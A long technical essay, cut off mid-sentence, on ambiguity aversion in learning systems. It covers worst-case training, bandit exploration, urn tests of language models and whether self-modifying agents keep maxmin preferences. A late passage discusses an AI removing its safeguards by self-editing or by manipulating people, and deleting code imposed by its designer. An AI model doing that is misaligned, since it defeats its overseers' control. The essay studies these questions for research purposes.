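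The result doesn't cover "not yellow", because that separates yellow from red. It also doesn't cover the two coins whose match caused dilation, even though a match is equally likely whatever the unknown coin's bias. In the coin example, the unknown coin has the same bias whether the fair coin lands heads or tails, which links ambiguity in one group to ambiguity in the other.

The conditions exclude much of what a designer would want her system to learn. No amount of news that satisfies them reveals anything about the mix of red and yellow balls. A learner that must reduce its ambiguity needs other kinds of news, and Lim's guarantee doesn't hold for those.

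### Learners that choose their own data

The objection doesn't apply to a model trained once on a given dataset, even if its designer is ambiguity-averse, because the model doesn't choose what to observe. The hospital's classifier, for example, labels whatever scans arrive. The objection matters for systems that decide which examples people should label, which product to test or which treatment to try. Many of these systems will never accept a loss to avoid information, but they may fail to look for it.

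Suppose the hospital could pay for a survey that reveals the future share w of portable scans. Model 1 has an expected loss of 0.10 + 0.40w and Model 2 has 0.20 + 0.10w, and the ambiguity set contains every share from 0 to 1. Without the survey, the worst-case objective selects Model 2, whose largest expected loss is 0.30. With the survey, the hospital could switch to Model 1 whenever w is below one third. But the worst case would still be a share of 1, where it would use Model 2 and have an expected loss of 0.30. A hospital that follows this objective therefore wouldn't pay anything for the survey. A Bayesian who thought every share equally likely would expect the survey to lower the loss from 0.25 to about 0.233, which would prevent roughly 167 errors in 10,000 scans.

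Storing a plan doesn't help, because the agent's later choices aren't why it skips the survey. Minimizing the largest regret would lead it to take the survey, since without it Model 2 has a regret of 0.10 if no scans are portable, and the survey would remove that regret. Whether the hospital needs a remedy depends on what it wants. A supplier whose contract sets a ceiling of 0.32 loses nothing by skipping the survey, because Model 2 meets the ceiling at every share, but a hospital that cares about the number of errors gives up a chance to reduce them.

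The same thing happens when the only way to learn about an option is to try it. Suppose arm A pays 0.5 in every round, and arm B pays either 0.8 or 0.2 in every round, so a single trial shows which. Let q be the probability that B is the better arm, and let T be the number of rounds. Trying B first gains 0.3T if B is better and costs 0.3 once if it isn't. It is worthwhile when

qT > 1 − q.

The worst case for any plan that tries B is the lowest q in the set, so a maxmin agent acts like a Bayesian who is sure of that value.

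| Lowest probability that B is better | Fewest rounds for which the agent tries B |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.20 | 5 |
| 0.05 | 20 |
| 0.01 | 100 |
| 0 | never |

If the set includes zero, the agent never tries B, however long it runs. Over 100 rounds it earns 50 from A and, if half of such arms are better than A, misses about another 15 on average. It would use a free report on B if given one.

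A cautious agent may also give up on B too soon. Suppose B now pays 1 with probability 0.8 or 0.2, and nothing otherwise, and there are 11 rounds. A Bayesian starts with q at 0.50, and a maxmin agent starts with a set of values for q from 0.20 to 0.80. Both try B. If the first trial pays nothing, which happens a fifth of the time even when B is better, the Bayesian's q drops to 0.20 and she tries B again. The maxmin agent's lowest q drops to 0.06, so it switches to A and never tries B again.

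Economists who study bandits with multiple priors describe this with the Gittins index, roughly the highest sure payment per round that an agent would give up to try an arm. In a ten-round version of the example where one trial of B reveals how good it is, the index for B is about 0.75 if q is 0.50, and 0.41 if the lowest q is 0.05. Jian Li showed in 2019 that a version of the index still identifies the best arm for a maxmin agent, under a condition like rectangularity. Taking a minimum over priors can't raise the index above its value under any one of them, so a wider set never makes an untried arm more attractive.

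People seem to behave partly like this. In experiments Christopher Anderson reported in 2012, subjects undervalued trying uncertain arms but offered too much to be told an arm's true average. The hospital's worst-case objective is more extreme, because it gives no value even to being told the average.

Pierpaolo Battigalli and colleagues showed in 2015 how such behavior can last. An agent that keeps using one strategy in a stable environment learns its payoffs but remains uncertain about the strategies it hasn't tested. The more it dislikes ambiguity, the less attractive those strategies look compared with the familiar one, and nothing it observes contradicts its view of them. A Bayesian can also get stuck with a familiar strategy if her q is low enough, but Battigalli and colleagues found that ambiguity aversion makes this possible in a wider range of situations. Optimistic scoring would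 make the agent try B. The problem could not arise in Aryal and colleagues' interval bandit, because the chances were reset at every step.

### Signs in a deployed system

A system avoids information if it gives up reward to act before a scheduled observation, switch off a free sensor, or fix an option in advance. To find out why, its designer can run the same task in the three ways shown in the table of urns. If the system does better when it looks and keeps to its plan than when it looks and replans, replanning is the problem. The designer should also check whether the observation uses time or budget that another observation needs, because avoiding it may then be sensible.

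Failing to seek information is harder to notice, because the system's forecasts about the options it uses keep improving. Suppose a lender's model rejects everyone from a town it has never served, because the default rate there could be as high as 40%. The lender sees repayments only from people it accepts, so after a year its range of possible default rates for that town hasn't narrowed, while the ranges for other towns have. A designer can check the system's records for rejected options whose ranges haven't narrowed, and for label requests that cluster where the model already does well.

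She can then test whether the caution is justified by having the system try some neglected options at random, such as approving a few randomly chosen applicants from the new town. If they repay as well as other customers, the model was rejecting good customers. A few bad loans would cost little compared with the value of what the lender could learn. Where a single trial could do serious harm, she should estimate the probability and size of that harm before running the test.

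## Check whether the trained model is itself ambiguity-averse

A lender's system might reject everyone from an unfamiliar town for any of three reasons. The designer may have trained the model with a worst-case objective. The trained model may forecast high default rates for places it has no data on. Or the model may forecast a range of 10% to 40%, and the program that approves loans may use only the top of the range. The objections to ambiguity aversion apply to whatever makes a series of choices, so the designer needs to know where the preference is. A test can show this even though the training objective doesn't.

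### A test with two urns

A single cautious choice is weak evidence of ambiguity aversion, because a pessimistic forecast would lead to the same choice. Ellsberg's second example separates the two. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. *Ambiguity preferences for health* explains that someone who prefers the known urn both when red wins and when black wins would have to think that each color has less than an even chance in the unknown urn.

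If all the prizes are equal, a model that treats the two colors as equally likely is indifferent between the urns, and it might pick the known urn every time to break the tie. The prize for the unknown urn should therefore be slightly larger.

| Winning color | Prize from the known urn | Prize from the unknown urn |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 10 | 11 |
| Black | 10 | 11 |

Let p be the chance of red in the unknown urn, and let u be a utility function with u(0) = 0. An expected-utility maximizer takes the known urn in both rows only if

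½u(10) ≥ p·u(11) and ½u(10) ≥ (1 − p)·u(11).

Adding these inequalities gives u(10) ≥ u(11), which is false for anyone who prefers more money. A maxmin agent whose p ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 values each bet on the unknown urn at 4.40 and each bet on the known urn at 5, so it chooses the known urn both times. The tester can measure how strong the preference is by raising the higher prize until the agent switches, which happens at 12.50 for this agent.

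The tester should ask the two questions in separate conversations, because a maxmin agent that sees both can appear to have no ambiguity aversion. Suppose a coin toss will decide which answer counts. Choosing the unknown urn both times wins 11 with probability one half, whatever the urn's mix, so a maxmin agent that evaluates its answers together will choose it both times. A person remembers the first question, but a tester can give each question to a fresh copy of the model.

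But fresh copies may not act on the same probabilities. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models reason about a case several times and then state a probability. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case depended on which chain of reasoning the model wrote. Two copies could therefore both choose the known urn because one expects few red balls and the other expects few black ones. The tester can rule this out by adding the rates at which copies choose the known urn for each color. No value of p justifies the known urn for both colors, so if only beliefs vary, the two rates can total at most 100%. If copies choose the known urn 80% of the time for each color, the total is 160%, which varying beliefs alone can't explain.

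She should also say that a coin toss determined the winning color after someone filled the urn. Otherwise the model might avoid the unknown urn because it could be rigged, which isn't ambiguity aversion. She should shuffle the order of the options too.

A single question can also test for ambiguity aversion. The model chooses among three bets, which pay 11 if it draws red from the unknown urn, 11 if it draws black from the unknown urn, or 10 if it draws red from the known urn. One of the first two bets always has at least an even chance of winning, so an expected-utility maximizer never takes the third, while the maxmin agent does.

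To measure the degree of ambiguity aversion, the tester could adapt the design in *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), in which people divide a budget among tickets on three states. They can avoid ambiguity entirely by buying equal payoffs on the two states with unknown odds. A risk-averse expected-utility maximizer with a smooth utility function does this at only one ratio of the two tickets' prices, while a maxmin agent may do it over a range of ratios.

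### When robust classifiers match ordinary ones

Worst-case training may leave no such pattern, and in some cases it doesn't even change what the model does. In *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (2016), Hu, Niu and colleagues study ambiguity sets, such as chi-squared and relative-entropy balls, that contain every distribution within a fixed divergence of the training distribution. Unlike Duchi and Namkoong's sets, these don't shrink as the sample grows.

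If each label is either right or wrong and all errors count the same, the worst-case distribution just puts more weight on the errors. In a chi-squared ball that allows a mean squared change in the weights of 0.25, a model with error rate e has a worst-case error rate of e + √(0.25·e(1 − e)). Models with error rates of 10%, 20% and 25% have worst-case error rates of 25%, 40% and 47%. Hu and colleagues prove that the worst-case error rate always ranks models in the same order as the ordinary error rate, except among models whose worst case has reached 100%.

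Designers usually train with a smoother loss, such as cross-entropy, because the error rate is hard to minimize directly. Hu and colleagues prove that worst-case training and ERM still match for common smoother losses if the designer can choose any classifier and knows the training distribution exactly. Some solution of the worst-case problem then gives every input its most probable label under the training distribution, as ERM would. For finite data and a limited class of models, they prove a weaker result that covers models with a single numerical output. Any point where worst-case training settles is also a point where ERM could settle with a loss that penalizes large errors more steeply. In classification, minimizing this steeper loss still favors the best labels for the training distribution, but it makes the model more sensitive to outliers. In regression, where the designer usually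 cares about the same loss in training and in use, the worst-case objective can provide real robustness.

The result depends on an ambiguity set that allows individual examples to be reweighted. The hospital's set contained only two distributions and their mixtures, so the weight on the model's errors could not be raised separately. The worst case could only increase the share of all portable scans, including those the model labeled correctly, which is why DRO chose Model 2 when ERM chose Model 1. Hu and colleagues recommend building this kind of structure into the ambiguity set.

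### Robust training as reweighted training

Even when DRO produces a different model from ERM, ERM could often have produced the same model from different data. *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias* (Słowik and Bottou, 2021) gives an example in which ERM correctly classifies 97% of a majority group and 58% of a minority group, while DRO correctly classifies 83% and 82%. The paper also proves that if DRO considers finitely many distributions and their expected losses are differentiable, then at any local minimum of the worst-case objective, the expected loss on some mixture of those distributions has zero slope.

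Suppose a classifier has one adjustable setting t, with an expected loss of t² on scans from fixed machines and (1 − t)² + 0.20 on blurrier scans from portable ones. Minimizing the worst-case loss gives t = 0.60, where both losses are 0.36. ERM would also give 0.60 if portable scans made up 60% of the training data. The trained classifier therefore can't show whether its designer feared the worst case or expected 60% of scans to be portable.

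Słowik and Bottou also prove a converse. Any model that minimizes the average loss on some mixture is a local minimum of a worst-case problem in which the designer subtracts a suitable constant from each group's loss. They suggest setting each constant to the lowest loss that the same kind of model could reach on that group alone, which amounts to minimizing the largest regret. In the example, those constants are 0 and 0.20, and t becomes 0.50.

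These results have exceptions. If the losses are convex, the point with zero slope is a minimum of the mixture's loss, but otherwise it can even be a maximum. Słowik and Bottou think this is unlikely in large networks, and they note that common DRO algorithms, which repeatedly raise the weight of the worst group, would fail to find such a point. The results also don't cover choosing from a short list of finished models. If the hospital can choose only Models 1, 3 or 4, the worst-case objective selects Model 3, which has a loss of 0.30 on both machines. But Model 1 has a lower average loss than Model 3 when fewer than half of the scans are portable, and Model 4 does when more than a fifth are, so no mixture favors Model 3.

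Later work on large networks found another reason why DRO may change little. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues reported in 2020 that a network able to fit every training example has almost no training loss on any group, even the worst one. DRO helped much more when they added strong regularization. Runtian Zhai and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under certain conditions, training such networks with any of a broad class of reweighting methods, including DRO variants, gives nearly the same solution as ERM.

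### One pessimistic belief or many

Worst-case training can also produce an ordinary expected-utility maximizer when the agent acts over many steps. Suppose a designer trains a delivery robot for floors whose grip she knows only within a range. If the slipperiest floor is the worst case for every policy, she is in effect training the robot on that floor alone, and it will act as though it were sure the floor is slippery. Even when different policies have different worst cases, the policy with the best guarantee is often also optimal for a single pessimistic distribution, as with Wald's minimax procedures. This holds under mild technical conditions if the agent can randomize and the uncertainty set is convex.

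In the urn test, a single pessimistic belief makes an agent avoid the unknown urn for only one color. An agent that acts as though the chance of red in the unknown urn were 0.3 takes the known urn when red wins, because the unknown one is worth only 3.30. When black wins, it takes the unknown urn, which is worth 7.70.

The result can differ if the worst case changes from one question to the next. Suppose a designer trains an agent on the urn questions themselves, with red winning in half of the episodes and black in the other half, and p ranges from 0.4 to 0.6 in her set.

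| Where she computes the worst case | Value of choosing the unknown urn twice | Value of choosing the known urn twice | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once, for the average over all episodes | 5.50 | 5.00 | unknown urn for both colors |
| Separately for each color | 4.40 | 5.00 | known urn for both colors |

In the first row, when red is less likely, the agent loses in one half of the episodes exactly what it gains in the other. In the second row, the worst case has few red balls when red wins and few black balls when black wins, so the agent learns to make Ellsberg's choices, which are not consistent with any single distribution. The robust Bellman equation takes the worst case separately in every state, so an agent trained with it would learn the second row's choices if the two questions were different states. An agent trained with rectangular sets could therefore fail the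 test.

### Worst cases computed at run time

A system can also make Ellsberg's choices when no training run used a worst-case objective. Suppose a company trains two reward models by ERM, one mostly on ratings from beginners and the other mostly on ratings from experts. A program writes three answers to a question, scores each with both models, and sends the answer whose lower score is highest.

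| Answer | Model A | Model B | Lowest score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written for beginners | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Written for experts | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| General | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The program sends the general answer, although neither reward model ranks it first. No weighted average of the scores would select it either, because for any weights, one of the other answers averages at least 0.55. If the program could also score a coin toss between the beginners' answer and the experts' answer, both models would give the toss 0.55, and the program would choose it over all three answers. Here the program hedges only because a line of its code takes the minimum score.

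The infra-Bayesian agent that Aryal and colleagues built also computes its worst case when it acts, but it can average over any models that its designer assigns weights to. Whether it is ambiguity-averse therefore depends on which uncertainties the designer leaves unweighted.

A language model can also learn the pattern from the program. Suppose the company trains a language model to write answers whose lowest reward-model score is high. The company computes the minimum separately for each answer, as in the second row of the urn table, so the language model learns to write general answers and will keep writing them after the company removes the reward models.

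If the designer doesn't want this, she can average the scores instead. If she keeps the minimum because a low score from either model signals a serious problem, she should test the whole system and not only its parts, because both reward models here would pass the urn test on their own.

### What an agent learns from a worst-case criterion

A training criterion determines which behavior is reinforced, but the trained model need not adopt that criterion as its own goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) distinguishes the objective that training optimizes from the objective that a trained model may pursue when it searches for good actions itself. Several objectives can lead to the same behavior in training, and the training process cannot directly distinguish them.

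Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in 2022 with agents that played a video game. In training, the coin that earned the reward was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents often ran past it to the end. They had learned something closer to "go right" than "get the coin".

Similarly, an agent that takes the known urn for both colors after worst-case training may only have learned to avoid options whose description gives no odds, rather than to compute a minimum. To distinguish the two, the tester can say that at least 60 of the 100 balls in the unknown urn are red and ask about red again. The lowest expected payoff from the unknown urn is now 6.60, so a maxmin agent switches to it, while an agent that only avoids options without stated odds stays with the known urn and gives up at least 1.60 in expected payoff.

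That habit would still cost the lender money, but narrowing the ambiguity set wouldn't fix it, because that helps only an agent that computes a worst case over the set. The designer would instead need to train the agent on examples where the option with unstated odds is clearly better.

### Language models' choices under ambiguity

Developers don't normally train language models with a worst-case objective, so testing these models for ambiguity aversion is a way to check whether it requires such training. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models a version of the two-urn test with a $20 prize for every bet. They put both questions in one prompt, told the model to treat them as separate, and repeated the prompt 100 times per model. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B chose the known urn for both colors every time.

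This is a true Ellsberg pair, so a belief that red balls are scarce can't explain the answers. But the prizes were equal, so a model that considered the colors equally likely could have made the same choices without lowering its expected winnings. Ellsberg's paradox is also in many textbooks, so a model may just be repeating the familiar answer. The answers date from 2024, and newer models have since replaced all four.

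*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller open models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3 families, with prizes of different sizes. Most chose the known urn almost every time, far more often than people typically do. One Olmo3 model seemed neutral, but its choices mostly followed the order of the options. When the odds were known, Qwen3-4B followed expected value closely if it could reason before answering, so a general dislike of risk doesn't explain its choices. But only a red ball won the prize, so a model that expected few red balls in the unknown urn would have answered the same way. Both urns again offered the same prize, so choosing the known urn never meant accepting a smaller one.

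The same study also tested ways of making models act sad. Adding a "sadness" direction to Qwen3-4B's internal activations made it choose the known urn less often, especially for large prizes, while a prompt asking it to act sad made it do so slightly more often. A preference that changes this easily is a weak basis for predicting what a model will do in another setting.

Helzner's *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) also used Ellsberg-style urns, with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but measured how reliably a model's choices follow expected utility. The score is zero for random choices and grows without limit as the model gets closer to always picking the best option. Helzner rules out using it to detect ambiguity aversion, because the statistical model assumes a single probability distribution. A language model that consistently made Ellsberg's choices, despite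 the higher prize for choosing otherwise, could get a low score and look merely erratic. Replacing expected utility with maxmin in the analysis is also difficult, because the minimum has kinks that the fitting method can't handle, and smoothing them adds a parameter that is hard to distinguish from reliability.

Smolin and Wilder's experiment used the most recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra. Each model answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game and forecasting the results of social-science experiments. Smolin and Wilder used some of a model's answers to infer its degree of belief, a single number between 0 and 1, and then used that number to predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs correctly. Adding a second number did not detectably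 improve the predictions.

This fits expected utility well, but the bets were all on the same side, so an agent that always used the lowest probability in a range would also seem to have a single degree of belief. The stated probabilities help distinguish the two. One bet gained 2 points if the event happened and lost 1 otherwise, so it is worth taking if the event's probability is above 33%. An agent that reports the middle of its range but bets on a minimum 10 percentage points lower would accept only when it reported at least 43%. Weaker models often required a higher probability for bets than for other versions of the same decision. This could be ambiguity aversion, although Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could also explain it. The strongest models showed little of this gap, but they might still have preferred a gamble with known odds to one with unknown odds, a choice the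 experiment didn't include.

None of these studies shows that training caused the preference. Bini and colleagues conjecture that models answer questions about preferences more like people because of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Some of their results fit this conjecture. Claude 2 mostly gave humanlike answers on one of six such questions. Claude 3 Haiku, a newer but small model, did so on three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus did so on four. But developers had used human feedback on all twelve models, and the newer ones also differed in size, data and design. Telling the models to act as rational investors who follow expected utility raised the share of rational answers to the six questions by only about 4 percentage points.

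A designer can learn more by testing one model at several stages of training. Suppose copies of the model choose the known urn 80% of the time for each color before worst-case training and 82% afterward. Nearly all of the preference predates worst-case training, so returning to ERM for the last stage would not remove it. If the rates instead rise from 30% to 80%, the worst-case stage is the likely cause. She can then use the question about 60 red balls to find out whether the model learned to weigh the worst case or only to avoid unstated odds.

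## Ask whether a self-modifying agent would keep ambiguity aversion

A model that comes out of training with Ellsberg's preferences could remove them if it can edit its own code or write the program that will act for it later. A designer who wants the model's caution to last therefore needs to know whether the model would have a reason to remove it.

### Binding itself before a coin lands

Suppose an agent knows only that a coin's chance of heads, p, is between 0.4 and 0.6. A bet on heads costs 50 cents and pays $1.10 if it wins. In the worst case, p is 0.4 and the expected gain is 0.4 × 110 − 50 = −6 cents, so a maxmin agent refuses the bet. It also refuses the same bet on tails, because p could be 0.6.

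Now suppose the agent will get only one of these offers, and a second coin, which is fair, decides which. If the agent promises in advance to accept, its expected gain in cents is

½(110p − 50) + ½(110(1 − p) − 50) = 5,

whatever p is. Before the fair coin lands, the agent therefore wants to accept either offer. Once the coin has landed, it faces a single bet worth −6 and refuses. An agent that foresees this would pay up to 5 cents to bind itself, or to answer before it sees the fair coin. If it can edit its own code, it has a reason to make itself accept.

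### Raiffa's coin

Howard Raiffa used a similar coin in his 1961 reply to Ellsberg. If someone tosses it to choose which color to bet on, she has an even chance of winning with a two-color urn, whatever the mix.

In *Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion*, Kuzmics, Rogers and Zhang (2023) based an experiment on this argument. One urn held 49 white balls and 51 red ones, and the other held 100 green and yellow balls in an unknown mix. A bet on white wins 49% of the time. Tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on green or yellow wins 50% of the time, however many balls are green, so nobody who can toss a coin should bet on white.

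People might bet on white anyway because they don't think of the coin, don't see how it helps or don't have one. They might also be unable to stick to the result, which is the difficulty that matters for a self-modifying agent. If the coin picks green, an ambiguity-averse person has a bet with unknown odds. She would rather toss again, and could keep tossing until she gives up and bets on white.

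Each subject made one choice. Some had an extra option, in which someone else tossed the coin after the draw and placed the bet for them. Some also watched two short videos. One explained that the coin gives an even chance of winning whichever color comes up, and the other explained that the odds are unknown once the coin has landed.

| Share who bet on white | No videos | Both videos |
|---|---|---|
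| Without the coin option | 45% | 58% |
| With the coin option | 37% | 23% |

Kuzmics and colleagues conclude that many people still approve of ambiguity aversion after thinking it over. The rise from 45% to 58% could easily be chance in groups of about 60, but the gap between 58% and 23% is too large to be chance. Where the coin option was available, the videos raised the share who took it from 26% to 55%. Explaining the argument didn't remove the preference in people who had to bind themselves, but it made them more willing to let someone else bind them. The 23% who still bet on white are hard to explain because standard theories of ambiguity aversion rule out that choice.

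### Whether the coin removes the ambiguity

An obvious objection to Raiffa's argument is that the agent will have only one of the two bets with unknown odds after the fair coin lands. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, distinguish randomizing after the uncertain event has happened from randomizing before it. Randomizing afterward hedges by evening out the payoffs across the possible states. Randomizing beforehand, in their view, only decides which ambiguous bet a person gets.

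The answer depends on where a program computes the worst case, as it did for the agent trained on the urn questions. Accepting is worth 5 if the program computes the worst case once, for the average of the two bets, and −6 if it computes the worst case separately for each bet and then averages.

An agent that computes the worst case separately for each result of the fair coin refuses to bet both before and after that coin lands, so it has no reason to bind itself. But that calculation sets p at 0.4 if the fair coin picks the heads bet and at 0.6 if it picks the tails bet, as a rectangular set would. A designer who knows that one coin can't affect the other doesn't believe that p depends on how the fair coin lands.

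Akita and Nakamura's decision maker may even dislike the toss. She can narrow her set of probabilities by thinking harder, but thinking has a cost. Suppose a bet on the temperature in Athens and a bet on the temperature in Beijing each have a lowest expected payoff of 30. Thinking about a city raises the lowest expected payoff of that city's bet to 35, at a cost of 1, so either bet alone is worth 34. If she has to think before a coin picks the bet, she has to think about both cities, so the toss is worth only 33.

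This is a plausible account of someone with limited attention. It gives less support to an agent that refuses the fair-coin offer, because accepting gives an even chance of winning however the other coin lands, and the agent can see that without any thought.

### What the agent would turn itself into

Suppose the agent computes the worst case once, for the average of the two bets, and can rewrite itself at no cost. It could become a Bayesian that sets p at one half, or it could keep the worst case but apply it only once, to whole policies, and then follow the best policy. It could also stay as it is and re-evaluate after each piece of news. The table gives the lowest expected gain in cents.

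| Agent | The fair coin picks the bet | Only the heads bet is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian with p at one half | accepts, 5 | accepts, −6 |
| Follows the best policy | accepts, 5 | refuses, 0 |
| Re-evaluates after the toss | refuses, 0 | refuses, 0 |

Following the best policy is at least as good as the alternatives in both columns by the agent's own standard, so the agent has a reason to stop re-evaluating, but not to become a Bayesian.

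Some people argue that an ambiguity-averse agent that commits to whole policies will act like a Bayesian. Kuzmics and colleagues cite a 2017 result by Kuzmics that seems to support this. In any decision problem, if a person can randomize and stick to the result, expected utility can explain every choice she would make under the standard theories of ambiguity aversion.

But the belief that explains the agent's choice can change from one problem to the next. Suppose the agent works out which bet it will get before it picks a policy. It refuses when only the heads bet is possible, and also when only the tails bet is possible. A Bayesian would refuse the heads bet only if they thought the probability of heads was at most 5/11, and the tails bet only if they thought it was at least 6/11, so no single belief justifies both refusals. Choosing whole policies therefore doesn't remove ambiguity aversion,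 although an observer would have to compare the agent's choices across problems to see it.

An agent could also choose not to modify itself because it values following the maxmin rule at every moment. It would then endorse its later refusal in advance, even though refusing gives up 5 cents. A designer could build such an agent but would need a reason to do so.

If the agent does change, adding a line of code that forces it to accept may not be enough. After the fair coin lands, an agent that still re-evaluates expects −6 from accepting, so it would try to delete the line. It has to replace the rule that does the re-evaluating. The infra-Bayesian update would work, because it keeps track of what the agent would have earned if the fair coin had landed the other way. Suppose the coin picks the heads bet. Accepting is worth

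½(110p − 50) + ½(60 − 110p) = 5,

while refusing is worth ½(60 − 110p), which can be as low as −3. The agent accepts and has no reason to undo the change.

AI safety researchers call it "tiling" when an agent's properties persist through this kind of self-modification. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski points out that a designer has to give an AI good safeguards and also make sure it won't be motivated to remove them, whether by editing itself or by manipulating people. Demski sketches tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility, including some that choose a policy without updating on their observations. Those results don't cover maxmin, but the fair-coin example suggests that a worst-case objective is more likely to persist if the agent applies it to whole policies than if it recomputes the worst case after every observation.

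### Whether the rule is worth keeping

A rule can be bad even if an agent has no reason to change it. One complaint about maxmin is that it doesn't provide the caution people want. Suppose a machine has two settings, and nobody knows which one is on. Under either setting, option A loses 1,000 with probability 99% and wins 99,300 with probability 1%, for an expected gain of 3. Option B gains 2 for certain under one setting and 10 for certain under the other. An agent using maxmin chooses A, because A's worst-case expected gain is 3 and B's is 2, and the agent will almost certainly lose 1,000. Someone who wants to avoid large losses can instead assign them a very low utility and maximize expected utility.

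Another complaint is that the rule requires an arbitrary line between two kinds of uncertainty. The agent in the coin example assumes the worst about the coin's bias but averages over how the coin lands. If it assumed the worst about both, it would refuse every bet it could lose.

Maxmin can also make an agent turn down generous offers. Suppose one of two tennis players wins 99% of the matches between them, but the agent doesn't know which. Someone offers it a bet on whichever player it likes, with a gain of 2 if that player wins and a loss of 1 otherwise. A bet on either player has a worst-case expected loss of 0.97, so the agent refuses, while a Bayesian who thinks each player equally likely to be the better one expects to gain 0.50. Raiffa's coin answers this complaint, because an agent that tosses a coin to pick a player and sticks to the result also expects to gain 0.50, whoever is better.

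Infra-Bayesians reply to the charge of arbitrariness by assuming the worst case only for what the agent can't model, such as other agents at least as complex as itself. If the true environment fits one of the agent's hypotheses, and the agent can learn which, then this approach guarantees that in the long run it earns at least the worst-case expected reward under that hypothesis. An agent that assumed the best case would have no such guarantee.

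That is a good reason for the rule if the designer wants a guaranteed minimum, but she still has to decide which uncertainties get no probability. Suppose one plan earns 10 normally and nothing if a meteor strikes, while another earns 1 either way. An agent with no probability for the meteor chooses the second plan. If its designer gives the meteor a probability of 5%, the first plan has an expected value of 9.5 and the agent chooses it. A self-modifying agent might also change which uncertainties get no probability, so the designer can't assume it will stay cautious about the same ones.

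### Whether exploitation would force a change

Even if an agent is content with its preferences, others might exploit them to make it lose resources. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-improving AI systems would tend toward maximizing expected utility, because other preferences waste resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky has made similar arguments.

The latest version comes from Elga and Gustafsson (2026), in *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*. They assume that the agent would rather bet on a fair coin than on an ambiguous one, whether the bet is on heads or tails, but not that it uses maxmin or any other particular formula. They also assume that its preferences are complete and transitive, that it looks ahead, and that any fee makes a bet less attractive to it but a small enough fee never reverses a preference. They make one more assumption, about how the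 agent responds to news.

Suppose the agent prefers fair heads to ambiguous heads and fair tails to ambiguous tails, and then learns whether the two coins match, as in the example of dilation. If they match, tickets on fair heads and ambiguous heads are the same bet, so it no longer prefers one to the other. If they don't, tickets on fair heads and ambiguous tails are the same bet, as are tickets on fair tails and ambiguous heads. The agent must then either stop preferring fair heads to ambiguous heads or start preferring ambiguous tails to fair tails. Whether or not the coins match, at least one of its two original preferences disappears or reverses.

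Someone can charge the agent for this. Let p again be between 0.4 and 0.6. A maxmin agent values a ticket that pays 10 on fair heads at 5, and one that pays 10 on ambiguous heads at 4. The agent owns the first ticket, which carries a fee of 0.10. If it does nothing, it will learn whether the coins match and may then swap its ticket for the second one, which has no fee. After either report, both tickets are worth 4 before the fee, so it will swap. At the start, the agent foresees this and values its position at 4. It will therefore pay another 0.10 to cancel the report and the swap, which leaves it with 4.80. It could have had 4.90 by refusing both the cancellation and the swap.

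The agent again pays to avoid information, but this argument applies to any theory of ambiguity aversion that meets its assumptions. Elga and Gustafsson also show that an agent that doesn't look ahead loses money in a similar series of trades.

Their assumption about news, Learning Elimination, is that outcomes the news has ruled out no longer affect the agent's preferences. An agent that follows its original policy violates this assumption. It keeps the ticket on fair heads after either report and pays only the first fee. Elga and Gustafsson find the assumption undemanding, and they are right when the agent is just reading a lottery ticket. *The Ellsberg paradox and money pumps* retells a case from Mark Machina in which the assumption seems less obvious. A mother with one treat and two children prefers tossing a coin to giving the treat to either child outright. Once the coin has landed,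 she gives the treat to the winner and doesn't want to toss again, because the loser had a fair chance. Her behavior makes sense, but she takes the lost chance into account because she cares about fairness. An agent betting for money has a different reason to consider outcomes that have been ruled out, which is that ignoring them costs it money.

An agent can sometimes escape real exploiters in the same way. *Ambiguous Contracts* (2023) studies employers who profit from a worker's ambiguity aversion by leaving the terms of payment vague. Suppose the worker doesn't know which of two pay schemes applies. Task A pays 10 under the first scheme and nothing under the second, and task B does the reverse. Task C, which the employer wants done, pays 4 under both. All three take the same effort. A maxmin worker picks C. If she can toss a coin between A and B and stick to the result, she expects 5 under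 either scheme, so the employer would have to raise the pay for C. *Ambiguous Contracts* proves that randomizing eliminates the employer's advantage, but notes the continuing dispute over whether a mental coin toss removes ambiguity.

Elliott Thornley argues that no theorem shows an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid choosing options that are worse for it in every respect. He was mainly defending agents that can't rank some options. Such agents can protect themselves by never choosing something worse than an option they already turned down. A maxmin agent ranks everything, but remembering past options can protect it too. Adam Bales also concluded in 2023 that the argument from exploitation doesn't show that advanced AI will behave like an expected-utility maximizer. Elga and Gustafsson themselves say that anyone who infers irrationality from exploitability still has many objections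 to answer. So exploitation gives an agent a reason to stop re-evaluating, but becoming a Bayesian is only one way to do that.

### Cost, foresight and timing

How strong a reason the agent has to change also depends on how much it loses by staying as it is. In the fair-coin example, it loses 5 cents per offer. If rewriting and testing its code costs 200 cents, the change pays for itself only after 40 such offers, so an agent that expects fewer should not make it.

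The agent also has to foresee its own refusal. An agent that assumes it will carry out its plans sees no need to bind itself, so it refuses when the time comes and loses the 5 cents. If it keeps records, it may notice the pattern after a few offers. An agent that doesn't expect any offers won't prepare for them either.

When it commits can matter even more. Suppose the agent will get the heads bet with probability 0.9 and the tails bet with probability 0.1. If it waits until it knows which bet it will get, it refuses either one. If it commits beforehand, it can plan to accept the tails bet whenever it comes up and the heads bet one time in nine. Its expected gain is then

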